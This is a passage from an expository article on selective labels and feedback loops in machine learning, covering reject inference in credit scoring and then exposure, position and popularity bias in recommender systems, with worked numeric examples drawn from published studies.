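minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *ŷ*(*x* + *a*) = 1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*),

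where *A*(*x*) contains only realistic changes. An applicant might save another $500, for example, but not another $100,000.

The table gives the approval rate for the censored group in three of the simulated settings.

| Setting | Representative initial data | No safeguard | Random approvals | Recourse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes improve repayment, and group membership affects it | 58.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
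| Changes improve repayment, and group membership does not affect it | 33.5% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Changes mostly raise only the score | 65.5% | 0.4% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 45.3% |

Retraining alone barely helped the group. The large simulated gains from recourse depend on the assumption that every refused applicant makes the suggested changes and reapplies, which real applicants often wouldn't do. Recourse also doesn't help people who can't make the required change, and the model may have changed by the time applicants reapply.

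Random approvals can reach any rejected applicant, but they reach members of small groups slowly. If a group accounts for 1% of refusals and the lender refuses 100 people per period, approving 1% of them at random adds one member of the group every 100 periods on average. Some of the people approved this way will default and damage their credit records. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* proposes combining the two safeguards when a lender does not know which features affect repayment.

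### How far retraining can drift

The loss function in the counterexample from Valdrighi and colleagues explains why retraining goes to the extreme. The parameter θ is the smaller group's score and −θ the larger group's, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0. If the lender could see every outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + *e*^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + *e*^−θ).

This increases with θ, so the best θ is 0. But on the smaller group's loans alone, the loss is log(1 + *e*^−θ), which keeps falling as θ grows.

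A model that starts at exactly zero stays there, because everyone then scores 0 and gets a loan. The example deliberately leaves a constant term out of the score, so the model cannot represent everybody repaying. It proves that the error can be as large as the range of models allows, but a typical lender's error may be much smaller.

Their remedy depends on a number *L* that limits how quickly the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants. In their lending simulation, *L* was 0.15. If accepted applicants at a distance of 1 from a refused applicant repay at a rate of 70%, the refused applicant's probability must lie between 55% and 85%. At a distance of 4, the range is 10% to 100%, which is almost uninformative. The ranges in the simulation averaged only about eight percentage points wide, but the applicants differed only in credit score and group label. With dozens of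 features, a refused applicant might have no close match among the accepted ones.

The method tolerated wrong guesses about *L* fairly well. With the correct value, the distance between the final model's parameters and those of the stable point was 0.212. Setting *L* 50% too high increased the distance to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the true probabilities may then fall outside the assumed ranges, and the guarantee no longer holds.

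### How much one lender never saw

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 53,367 led to loans with a known final outcome, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660, so it made no loans to the 180,903 applicants (46%) with lower scores. It also made none to the 23,097 with no recorded score. LendingClub therefore had no known outcomes for borrowers comparable to these two groups, which together made up more than half of its applicants.

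Coverage was also thin above 660, where about 29% of applications led to loans. Mansouri trained a model to predict who received a loan, and it estimated a chance below 2% for three quarters of all applicants. Some of the model's ability to tell accepted from rejected applicants may come from differences in how the files recorded loan amounts and credit scores for the two groups.

The missing outcomes can change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models by their average loss on the worst-predicted 5% of cases. On accepted applicants alone, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest loss, at 0.661, compared with 0.795 for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. When Mansouri estimated the loss for all applicants, boosting had the lowest, at 0.733, and the weighted regression had the highest, at 0.813.

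These estimates assume that labels are missing at random. To relax this assumption, Mansouri lets the odds of default differ between accepted and rejected applicants with the same features, by a factor of up to Γ. For example, if half of the accepted applicants default, then at Γ = 2 the default rate among similar rejected applicants can be anywhere from one third to two thirds. Boosting still ranked first at Γ = 2, because its loss was between 0.703 and 0.759 and the lowest possible loss for either of the other models was 0.770. At Γ = 3 the ranges overlapped, so the ranking was no longer certain. These figures all depend on a model that extrapolates from borrowers above 660 to applicants below it, and there are no repayment records to check the extrapolation against.

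Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the uncertainty. In a separate simulation with Γ = 2, Mansouri increased the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 records, and the average width of the interval for a model's loss fell from 0.614 to 0.147. But 0.095 of the remaining 0.147 came from the missing labels and would persist even with unlimited data.

### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

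A common correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the rare cases in it. If the lender accepted applicants with features *x* with probability P(*a* = 1 | *x*), each accepted one receives the weight

*w*(*x*) = 1 / P(*a* = 1 | *x*).

If a lender accepted one in ten applicants of a certain kind, weighting counts each accepted applicant as ten. If it accepted none, the formula divides by zero, and there are no cases to weight. LendingClub's 53,367 loans included no borrowers with a score below 660, so no choice of weights could make the data represent them.

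The method therefore requires that labels be missing at random and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, which statisticians call *positivity*. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because decision-makers consistently reject the cases they find easy to judge. A model trained only on accepted applicants estimates P(*y* | *X*, *a* = 1), but the lender needs P(*y* | *X*), which covers all applicants. If labels are missing at random, the two are equal for the kinds of applicant that lenders sometimes accept. For other kinds, the model extrapolates, and its predictions depend on the shape of curve its designers chose.

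Lenders can find it hard to satisfy both conditions. A lender that follows a strict threshold on recorded features has labels that are missing at random, but it has none for applicants who don't meet the threshold. If staff make exceptions, the lender gets labels for a few of these applicants, but staff may choose them for unrecorded reasons, and then the labels are missing not at random.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' judgement to fill in missing outcomes. They added a report to the training data as a case with no placement if the estimated chance that call workers would investigate it was below 5%. This made little difference on the hotline's real data, because few reports fell below 5%. They then built a partly artificial version of the data in which workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more reports. In this version, a model trained only on investigated reports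 performed poorly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated reports did not reveal the problem.

The remedy works only if the experts are right when they agree. In lending, it would mean recording applicants as defaulters if the previous system almost always refused applicants like them. If that system had underestimated how likely a group was to repay, the new model would learn the error from these labels, whereas without the remedy it would only lack the evidence to correct it.

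## Reject inference and how well it works

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling in the hotline's missing outcomes with the judgement of the people who made the decisions. Lenders have done something similar for decades, called *reject inference*. They estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid and use the estimates to train the next model. Some methods give each rejected applicant a label, while others reweight the accepted applicants or change how the model treats them. All these methods need an assumption about people whose repayment the lender never saw.

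### Labels made from scores

In *hard-cutoff labelling*, the lender fits a model to accepted applicants and uses it to score the rejected ones. The lender labels rejected applicants as defaulters if their predicted probability of default exceeds a chosen cutoff, and as having repaid otherwise, then trains the next model on the real and invented labels together. This assumes that a model fitted to accepted applicants is also accurate for rejected ones.

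In *parcelling*, lenders divide applicants into score bands and assume a default rate for the rejected applicants in each band. They often set this rate above the one they observed among accepted applicants with similar scores. They then randomly label the rejected applicants in each band as defaulting or repaying, in proportions that match the assumed rate.

Suppose a lender has rejected five applicants, and its cutoff for labelling is 0.5. For parcelling, it uses one band below 0.5 and another above. Accepted applicants defaulted at a rate of 40% in the lower band and 56% in the upper one. The lender guesses that rejected applicants are 1.25 times as likely to default, which gives them default rates of 50% and 70%.

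| Applicant | Predicted probability of default | Hard-cutoff label | Assumed default rate in parcelling | One possible parcelling label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | Repaid | 50% | Defaulted |
| B | 0.45 | Repaid | 50% | Repaid |
| C | 0.55 | Defaulted | 70% | Defaulted |
| D | 0.70 | Defaulted | 70% | Repaid |
| E | 0.90 | Defaulted | 70% | Defaulted |

The old model put C's chance of default at 55%, close to even. Hard-cutoff labelling records that estimate as a default, so C's row in the successor's training data looks the same as that of a borrower who really stopped paying. If the lender had accepted 20 people like C, of whom 11 defaulted, and rejected 100 more, the successor would train on 111 defaults in 120 rows. Its estimate for this kind of applicant would rise from 55% to 92.5%, although the lender has no new information about them.

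With parcelling, about 70 of the 100 rejected applicants would count as defaulters, and the estimate would rise to 67.5%. That is an improvement only if the lender guessed the multiplier correctly, and the lender has no repayment data to check the guess. The old model still has some influence, because its scores determine each applicant's band.

A variant called *fuzzy augmentation* enters each rejected applicant twice. C would appear as a defaulter with a weight of 0.55 and as a repayer with a weight of 0.45, which leaves the estimate at 55%. If a logistic regression supplies the weights and the lender refits the same regression with the added rows, the coefficients don't change, because those rows exactly match its existing predictions. Fuzzy augmentation therefore keeps the old model's errors without enlarging them.

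In *self-learning*, the lender labels only the rejected applicants its model is most confident about, retrains the model, scores the rest, and repeats. This assumes that confident predictions are reliable. But rejected applicants differ from those the model learned from, so the model can be confidently wrong about them, and each round of retraining builds on earlier mistakes.

### Reweighting and selection models

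Reweighting, which credit analysts also call augmentation, gives more weight to accepted applicants who had a low chance of acceptance, without inventing labels for rejected applicants. The lender estimates that chance with a model and sorts applicants into bands by its scores. Each accepted applicant's weight is the number of applicants in their band divided by the number accepted in it. The method assumes that accepted and rejected applicants in a band would repay at the same rate.

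If labels are missing at random, there may be nothing to correct. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, show this with the log-likelihood, which measures how well a model's parameters fit the data. It splits into two sums:

Σ log *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) over accepted applicants + Σ log *p*_φ(*a* | *x*) over all applicants.

Here θ describes repayment and φ describes acceptance. Rejected applicants appear only in the second sum, so they do not affect θ if the two sets of parameters are unrelated. A logistic regression of the right form is therefore unbiased even when fitted only to accepted applicants. This argument does not cover methods such as decision trees, which are sensitive to the mix of applicants in the data.

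Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, conclude that a lender who reweights its accepted borrowers is implicitly admitting that its model has the wrong form. For example, the lender may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves among riskier applicants. Giving more weight to the riskiest accepted borrowers can make the line fit those applicants better, but the estimates become less precise because they rest on fewer people.

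Selection models are meant for labels that are missing not at random. The version for yes-or-no outcomes, the *bivariate probit* model, has two equations:

*d*\* = *f*(*x*) + ε₁ and *a*\* = *g*(*z*) + ε₂.

A borrower defaults if *d*\* is at least zero, and the lender accepts an applicant if *a*\* is at least zero. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ represent whatever the recorded features *x* and *z* leave out. If a branch manager turns someone down because of a worrying conversation, and such conversations predict default, the two errors are correlated. The model estimates both equations and this correlation, ρ, together, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. Heckman's original model used the same idea for continuous outcomes, such as wages.

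Banasik and Crook found that this can help only when something outside the old scorecard influenced acceptance, also affects repayment, and is missing from the new model's features. It can't help a lender that followed its scorecard exactly and later deleted one of the columns. That lender's labels are missing not at random, but its acceptance equation has no error term for the repayment error to correlate with.

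### Tests with outcomes for would-be rejects

Lenders can rarely check these methods, but one lender in Britain accepted almost everyone who applied for a credit product during a period in 1997. It also recorded whom it would normally have rejected. The data cover 12,208 applicants, of whom about 35% were "bad", meaning that the lender sent their accounts for debt recovery within a year.

Banasik, Crook and Thomas used these data in 2003 to test the bivariate probit model. They found a modest gap between a model trained on accepted applicants and one trained on all applicants, and the method closed very little of it.

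*Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2004) found almost nothing to gain under the lender's usual rule, which accepted about two thirds of applicants. A model trained on applicants the rule would have accepted had an AUC of 0.7818 on a sample of all applicants, compared with 0.7837 for a model trained on everyone. Reweighting reduced the first model's AUC to 0.7765.

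To imitate stricter lenders, the researchers then built an acceptance scorecard from the 2,540 Scottish applicants, as a stand-in for an older model, and used it to rank the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales. Good payers made up 89% of the top fifth and 45% of the bottom fifth. The researchers could then treat only the top fifth, the top two fifths and so on as accepted, and test each model on 3,222 applicants from the whole range.

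The table gives the AUCs from Banasik and Crook's 2007 paper, which also combined the two corrections. A model trained on all applicants scored 0.8049.

| Share accepted | Accepted only, no correction | Reweighting | Bivariate probit | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7821 | 0.7362 | 0.7844 | 0.7502 |
| 40% | 0.7932 | 0.7083 | 0.7935 | 0.7001 |
| 60% | 0.8009 | 0.7808 | 0.8010 | 0.7830 |
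| 80% | 0.8039 | 0.8027 | 0.8039 | 0.8025 |

Even the small advantage of the bivariate probit model in the first row comes mostly from using a probit instead of a logistic regression. A plain probit scored 0.7842 there, so the correction added only 0.0002. The estimated correlations between the two errors lay between −0.10 and −0.01, and none was statistically significant, so there was almost no correlation for the selection equation to correct.

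Reweighting did the most damage when the lender was strict, which is also when a correction would be most useful. At 20% acceptance, the training data contained 1,289 accepted and 5,157 rejected applicants. In the group with the lowest predicted chances of acceptance, 37 accepted applicants had to represent 4,641 people, so each would count about 125 times. Of those 37, 31 (84%) were good payers, compared with 61% of all rejected applicants, so the method gave heavy weight to a few people who were much better risks than the applicants they represented.

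Crook and Banasik also tested hard-cutoff labelling, which they call extrapolation. At 20% acceptance, it classified 69.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 70.2% for the uncorrected model and 73.7% for a model trained on everyone. With looser acceptance rules, extrapolation did slightly better than the uncorrected model in some cases and slightly worse in others. They judged the method "both useless and harmless", but they applied it only once, so its labels could not build up over generations of models.

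The strict lender mainly lacked the proportion of bad payers among all applicants. When the researchers moved the uncorrected model's cutoff to match this proportion, the model classified 72.6% correctly, which closed about two thirds of the gap. They concluded that a good estimate of the proportion would help more than adjusting a large set of coefficients. Estimates based on rejected applicants' scores were too inaccurate to be useful, but a lender could measure the proportion directly by approving a random sample of applicants.

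All three papers use data from the same lender, whose decisions followed a statistical rule with no manual exceptions. Banasik and Crook accept that reject inference may do better elsewhere, particularly where the lender's decisions drew on useful information that the new model lacks.

### No method wins everywhere

Ehrhardt and colleagues compared the common methods on simulated data and on loans from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, a large European lender. They imposed a stricter approval rule on loans that the company had granted, so they knew the outcomes of the applicants they treated as rejected. No method performed best in every test. Even a method that did best in such an experiment may not be the right choice for a working lender, because the researchers control why labels are missing, and a lender often doesn't know why.

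They also criticise studies that test only on accepted applicants, or on rejected applicants whose outcomes a model has inferred. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) shows that testing only on accepted applicants can mislead. Labelling all rejected applicants as bad did better than ignoring them on accepted cases, but worse on an unbiased sample. Parcelling came last among the methods on accepted cases, but on the unbiased sample it had a higher AUC than ignoring rejects.

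New methods often look good in the papers that introduce them. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found no benefit from reclassification, fuzzy parcelling or reweighting, while its own two models beat every alternative tested on most measures. The most persuasive evidence for a new method comes from the Spanish micro-lender Monedo, because the method was tested on loans that the lender had approved at random.

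### A modest gain from better training

Kozodoi and colleagues designed *bias-aware self-learning* to keep self-learning's mistakes from spreading. It labels only some of the rejected applicants and doesn't try to remove all the bias from the data.

1. An algorithm trained on accepted applicants measures how unusual each rejected one is. The method drops those who are least like accepted applicants, because their labels would be unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they would add little information.
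2. A logistic regression scores a random sample of the remaining applicants. The method labels only those with extreme scores, and it adds more defaulters than repayers because rejected applicants should be riskier on average.
3. A more powerful tree-based model, XGBoost, trains on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
4. The process repeats until the tree-based model stops improving on a test sample that includes rejected applicants, or until no confident labels remain.

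Using one kind of model for labelling and another for lending reduces the risk that a model will reinforce its own mistakes. The simpler model, a logistic regression, also has an advantage with unfamiliar applicants because it can continue a trend beyond the values it has seen, while a decision tree gives everyone past its last dividing point the same prediction.

The next table gives some of the results on Monedo's random approvals. The bad rate is the share of accepted loans that are bad when the lender accepts the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

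| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Ignoring rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Hard-cutoff labelling | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labelling all rejects as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |

The best method lowered the bad rate by 1.8 percentage points. Hard-cutoff labelling ranked applicants slightly better overall than ignoring rejects did, but it selected a worse set of loans. The bivariate probit model performed poorly with 2,409 features. Monedo also automated its approvals, so there was probably little unrecorded judgement for the model to correct.

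In the simulation, bias-aware self-learning undid about a quarter of the damage from missing labels. It helped when the lender accepted less than 20% of applicants, in a population where 30% would repay. It helped less when good and bad applicants were hard to tell apart. A Heckman model did better once staff overrode more than roughly 20% of the scorecard's decisions, but performed very poorly when there were few overrides. On the Monedo data, the largest gain came from the first step, filtering out unsuitable applicants. When the researchers labeled everyone, errors in the labels outweighed the benefit of a more representative sample.

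### A larger gain from better testing

Kozodoi and colleagues also used rejected applicants to test models, in a procedure they call *Bayesian evaluation*. Each rejected applicant gets a probability of default, usually from the current scorecard. Each round of the procedure uses that probability to draw a random label for the applicant, then calculates the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. The rounds repeat until the average performance settles. For the five applicants in the first table, each round would contain 2.95 defaults on average. C would default in 55% of rounds, instead of being labeled a defaulter every time.

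The evaluation still depends on the current scorecard's predictions, so it will be too optimistic if the scorecard underestimates the risk of every rejected applicant. But the researchers found that even badly distorted probabilities gave a better estimate than leaving rejected applicants out. On the Monedo data, the typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011, and the error in the estimated bad rate fell from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Reweighting the test sample, the main alternative, had errors of 0.128 and 3.2 points.

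The financial benefit comes from choosing how many people to accept. A lender that tests its model on its own past approvals expects too few defaults, so it may set its acceptance rate too high. The researchers used each evaluation method to choose the most profitable rate between 10% and 50%, then calculated the profit at that rate using the random approvals. They assumed an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed when a borrower defaulted.

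Bayesian evaluation added $29.27 per loan, while bias-aware self-learning added $2.97. The researchers describe the larger figure as a profit improvement of about 8%, and it is also about 8% of the average loan. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other estimate that Bayesian evaluation adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on the average loan. On either figure, Bayesian evaluation added several times as much as bias-aware self-learning.

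### Reject inference over repeated cycles

Most studies apply reject inference once, but a lender that retrains its model regularly would apply it each time. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Bruno Scarone and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, June 2026) examines this repeated use. Scarone summarises the paper's experiments in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (2026).

The simulated lender starts with a random sample, so its first model is free of selection bias. In each of ten cycles, it approves the new applicants its current model predicts will repay, observes their outcomes and retrains. The researchers ran the simulation on three credit datasets with two types of tree-based model. They compared five reject inference methods with a lender that ignores rejected applicants and an "oracle" that has access to everyone's true outcome.

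The proportion of defaulters in the training data was a useful diagnostic. In a dataset where 22.0% of the population defaulted, this proportion fell to 17.1% after ten cycles for the lender that ignored rejected applicants. It rose to 26.8% with hard-cutoff labelling, which Scarone calls simple extrapolation.

A single round of lending can produce gaps of this size. Suppose 22 of 100 applicants would default, and the model rejects 12 people, of whom 7 would default and 5 would repay. The 88 accepted applicants include 15 defaulters, or 17%, which is below the true rate of 22%. If the lender then labels all 12 rejected applicants as defaulters, the default rate in the data rises to 27%, which is too high because five people who would have repaid are recorded as defaulters.

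Such labels also make the model look more accurate in tests than it is. It made the right decision for 80 of the 100 applicants, rejecting 7 who would default and accepting 73 who would repay. Testing against the invented labels raises that count to 85, because the 5 repayers it wrongly rejected are counted as correct rejections.

Ordinary accuracy can mislead even when the test labels are correct. According to Bücker, the June paper found that reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of one class, such as defaulters, that a model identifies. The following invented example shows how this can happen with 100 applicants, 22 of whom would default.

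| | Defaulters rejected | Defaulters accepted | Repayers rejected | Repayers accepted | Accuracy | Recall of defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 14 | 8 | 16 | 62 | 76% | 64% |
| Later model | 3 | 19 | 1 | 77 | 80% | 14% |

The later model misses 11 more defaulters but wrongly rejects 15 fewer repayers, so its accuracy rises by four points. Because most applicants repay, a model that accepts nearly everyone can be highly accurate while catching hardly any defaulters.

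Scarone's own summary differs from Bücker's description in reporting that hard-cutoff labelling had the highest accuracy *and* the highest recall of the seven strategies in every experiment. The two accounts may refer to recall for different classes, since neither specifies one. In the invented example, recall of repayers rises from 79% to 99% while recall of defaulters falls sharply. Both accounts support the warning against choosing a method by accuracy. The oracle had the most information but was less accurate than the lender that ignored rejected applicants, and a lender choosing by accuracy would have picked the method that distorted its data.

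Fuzzy augmentation and a method called Twins matched the population's proportion of defaulters about as closely as the oracle did. They also did better on *Kickout*, which here means the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid. In the example with 12 rejections, Kickout is 7/12 − 5/12, or about 0.17. A lender can't calculate Kickout without knowing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

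Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose approving some rejected applicants to observe their outcomes. They report that approving 2–5% of them is enough to diagnose how badly the feedback loop has distorted the data, while barely reducing accuracy. In one experiment, even approving all rejected applicants reduced accuracy by only 1.5%, while Kickout rose by 16%. Lenders could lose more to defaults than those figures suggest. The sample may also be small. If a lender rejects 1,000 people per cycle, 2–5% means 20 to 50 loans. With a default rate near one half, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points for 20 loans and 14 for 50. One cycle could reveal a large distortion but would add little to the training data.

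### When the data cannot determine the correction

Bücker's reanalysis of a German bank's records raises a more basic problem. The bank received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. In 2013, Bücker and colleagues had used these data to estimate how strongly acceptance depended on whether an applicant would repay, after accounting for the 13 recorded characteristics. This required a shadow variable, one that predicts repayment but does not affect acceptance.

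They chose the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, because it had the weakest connection with acceptance. In the reanalysis, it hardly predicted repayment either. Its test statistic was 0.33, and Bücker requires at least 10. Only the credit bureau score passed, but it also strongly influenced acceptance.

The 2013 estimate implied that a good payer's odds of acceptance were about 939 times those of a bad payer with the same recorded characteristics. In the reanalysis, the 95% range for this ratio ran from 1.6 to about 630,000. The range is so wide that the bank's decisions could have contained almost no information beyond the recorded data or been nearly infallible. Bücker adds that the method behind this range does not guarantee 95% coverage when the shadow variable is so weak.

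Reweighting would not have fixed the analysis. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, and the largest weight was 307. The 4,000 weighted loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out new customers would reduce the problem, but the bank most needs an answer for them.

Bücker proves that a characteristic cannot serve as a shadow variable if the scorecard uses it even partly. The best candidates are therefore characteristics that predict default in a way the scorecard cannot represent. For instance, if default is most likely among applicants with very low or very high values of a characteristic, a scorecard that allows only linear effects could miss the pattern entirely.

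A lender can still check which conclusions would hold under a limited amount of hidden selection. Bücker allowed good payers to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad payers with the same recorded characteristics. In the repayment model for existing customers, nine coefficients were statistically significant when estimated on accepted applicants alone. Under the weaker assumption, only the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class still had a clear direction at the 95% level, with applicants in that class more likely to default.

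### The disagreement over its use and fairness

Lenders continue to use reject inference, and some report good results. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) says parcelling played a "crucial role" in a scorecard for subprime borrowers that used bank transaction data and outperformed credit bureau scores. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a field divided between people who attribute any benefit to chance and others who consider reject inference good practice with moderate gains.

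A careful reject inference method helped Monedo, where approvals were selective and the data unusually detailed, but simple methods added little or did harm when researchers could check them. The assumption that rejected applicants are worse risks than accepted ones with the same score is also weaker than it sounds. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that some applicants count as not financed because they found a better offer elsewhere, so a lender that treats them as risky rejects will misjudge them.

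Supporters also present reject inference as a way to widen access to credit. Mirpourian (2024) argues in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, a report for the non-profit Women's World Banking, that lenders who consider rejected applicants may find good customers they have been turning away. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* proposes a self-learning method for widening access and reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and a measure based on Kickout.

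Whether reject inference helps a wrongly rejected group depends on where the group's labels come from. Suppose the old model puts a group's default rate at 55% when the true rate is 30%, and the lender accepts anyone below 50%. If the lender ignores rejected applicants, the error persists, but if it later accepted people up to 60%, it would admit the group and get the evidence to correct the estimate. With hard-cutoff labelling, the estimate could already have risen above 90%, as it did for applicants like C, and the group would still be rejected. Parcelling with a multiplier above 1 also raises the estimate, while fuzzy augmentation would leave it at 55%.

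Overall performance figures may not reveal such harm. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) found that a model retrained only on accepted borrowers could appear to improve while becoming more unfair.

Repayment records from other lenders can provide information about rejected applicants that a model's own scores lack. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases by Ash and Meester, who used credit bureau data on how rejected applicants had repaid other lenders. Their estimates of the share of bad leases were much closer to the truth than estimates based on accepted applicants alone. Such records could correct one lender's mistake about a group if other lenders had not made the same mistake.

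## Recommender systems that learn from clicks on their own recommendations

A platform can't observe whether a user would have clicked on an item it didn't show, just as a lender can't observe how a rejected applicant would have repaid. A poor recommendation does much less harm than a bad loan, so the platform can tolerate more mistakes. But if it always shows the highest-scoring items, it will leave some mistakes uncorrected because it won't collect clicks on items it wrongly scored too low to show.

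### From ranking to label

A recommender scores each item for each user and shows the highest-scoring items. The ranking therefore determines each item's *exposure*, meaning whether a user sees it and how prominently. Users can click only on what they see, and those clicks become the labels for the next model.

Suppose two videos, A and B, would each be clicked by 10% of the people who see them. After 100 showings each, A happens to have 12 clicks and B has 9, so the platform then shows only A. After another 1,000 showings, A has about 112 clicks in 1,100, or 10.2%, which is very close to the true rate. The estimate for B is still 9%, and retraining on these records can't correct it.

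B is shown again only if A's recorded rate falls below 9%. If the platform recalculates the rates after every showing, the chance that a bad run will push A's rate that low at some point is nearly even. If hundreds of videos ranked above B, it could wait much longer.

This example assumes that the training data includes how often the platform showed each video. Many recommenders learn from clicks, purchases or views alone, and their developers often treat everything a user didn't click as a negative example. If the 1,200 showings went to 1,200 different people, B's estimated click rate would then be 9 out of 1,200, or 0.75%, although 1,100 of those people never saw it. The estimate keeps falling as more people see only A, so the error grows.

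The absence of a click doesn't always mean that the user disliked the item, because the user may never have seen it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this problem *exposure bias* in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. They note that some researchers call it "previous model bias", because the previous recommender decided what people saw. Exposure also depends on what users search for and what their friends share.

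*Position bias* distorts the click rates of items that users are shown, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom and tend to trust the system's first choices. Suppose everyone looks at the first position but only 30% look at the fifth. Two videos that would each be clicked by 10% of the people who look at them will then have recorded click rates of 10% and 3% in those positions. A successor model trained on these clicks without accounting for position will rate the first video as more than three times as appealing.

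In the definition that Chen and colleagues use, a recommender system has *popularity bias* if it recommends popular items more often than their popularity justifies. For example, a film with 10% of all views might get 20% of the recommendations. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, found no agreed definition. Some researchers count any emphasis on popular items, and others apply the term to the skewed training data. The survey separates the skew that a recommender adds from the skew that would exist anyway because some films appeal to more people. The distinction matters here because a successor that reproduces a natural difference in popularity hasn't inherited an error.

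### Two early simulations

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, because few researchers outside the large platforms can experiment on a live recommender. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) describes a simulation in which 100 people each chose one item per round, with ten new items added each round. Every item had a fixed value for each person. People weighed the value they could foresee against the item's place in the list, so the tenth item had to look about 6.3 times as good as the first to be chosen over it.

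In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds without personalised recommendations, and observed the next 50 rounds. In the other, they trained each recommender after ten rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their chosen items overlapped. The benchmark was an ideal recommender that was given every item's true value to every user.

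When recommenders were trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. When they were retrained repeatedly, the difference kept growing under every recommender except random selection, with no corresponding increase in the value people got from their choices. The people who got the least value generally had choices most like those of their nearest neighbour.

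The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of retraining. The model trained only once learned from 50 rounds of choices made before any personalised recommendations, while the retrained model started with ten such rounds.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on the data, simulated users accepting some of its suggestions, and added those films to the users' profiles with estimated ratings. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms they tested, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell.

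They also give a simple formula for the rise. Suppose the data contain *N* ratings, the recommended films are more popular than those in the data by an average of θ, and users accept *K* of them. The average popularity in the data then rises by

*K*θ / (*N* + *K*).

With 1,000 existing ratings, 100 accepted recommendations and a θ of 22, the average popularity rises by 2. The next recommender learns from this more popular mix of items. The formula is based on the assumption that θ stays positive, so it describes amplification but does not prove that every recommender causes it.

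Men had supplied about 75% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, women's recorded film genre preferences moved further from their starting point than men's did, and they moved towards those of the mostly male original population. The researchers point out that this shift was in the profiles, not in what the women liked. A later model trained on those profiles would still treat the recorded preferences as the women's own.

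### When recommendations change people's interests

Recommendations may also change what people like. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item at time *t* by a number μₜ, which is positive for a liked item and negative for a disliked one. In the simplest version of their theory, each showing changes it according to

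μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, an initial interest of 1 grows to about 10.8 after 25 showings, and an initial interest of −1 falls to about −10.8, so mild likes and dislikes both become strong. If *k* is between −2 and 0, as it might be when people tire of what they see repeatedly, interest settles at a fixed level instead.

Jiang and colleagues call interest *weakly degenerate* if its largest departures from the starting point grow without limit, even if it sometimes returns. They call it *strongly degenerate* if it moves ever further away and stays away. They prove that weak degeneracy needs only mild conditions, essentially that interest always has some chance of rising when above a certain level and of falling when below it. Strong degeneracy also requires limited step sizes and a consistent tendency to move further outwards at the extremes.

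In one simulation, clicking on an item moved the user's interest in one direction and ignoring it moved that interest in the other. An "oracle" that always knew the user's current interests drove those interests to extremes fastest, followed by two algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and then by random selection. Because the oracle made no errors about the user's interests, better predictions alone would not prevent this drift. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, this is an individual loop, because the person changes while the labels remain accurate.

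Exploration means showing some items the model would not otherwise choose. A little exploration, added as random noise in the oracle's scores, sped up the drift because it helped the oracle find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

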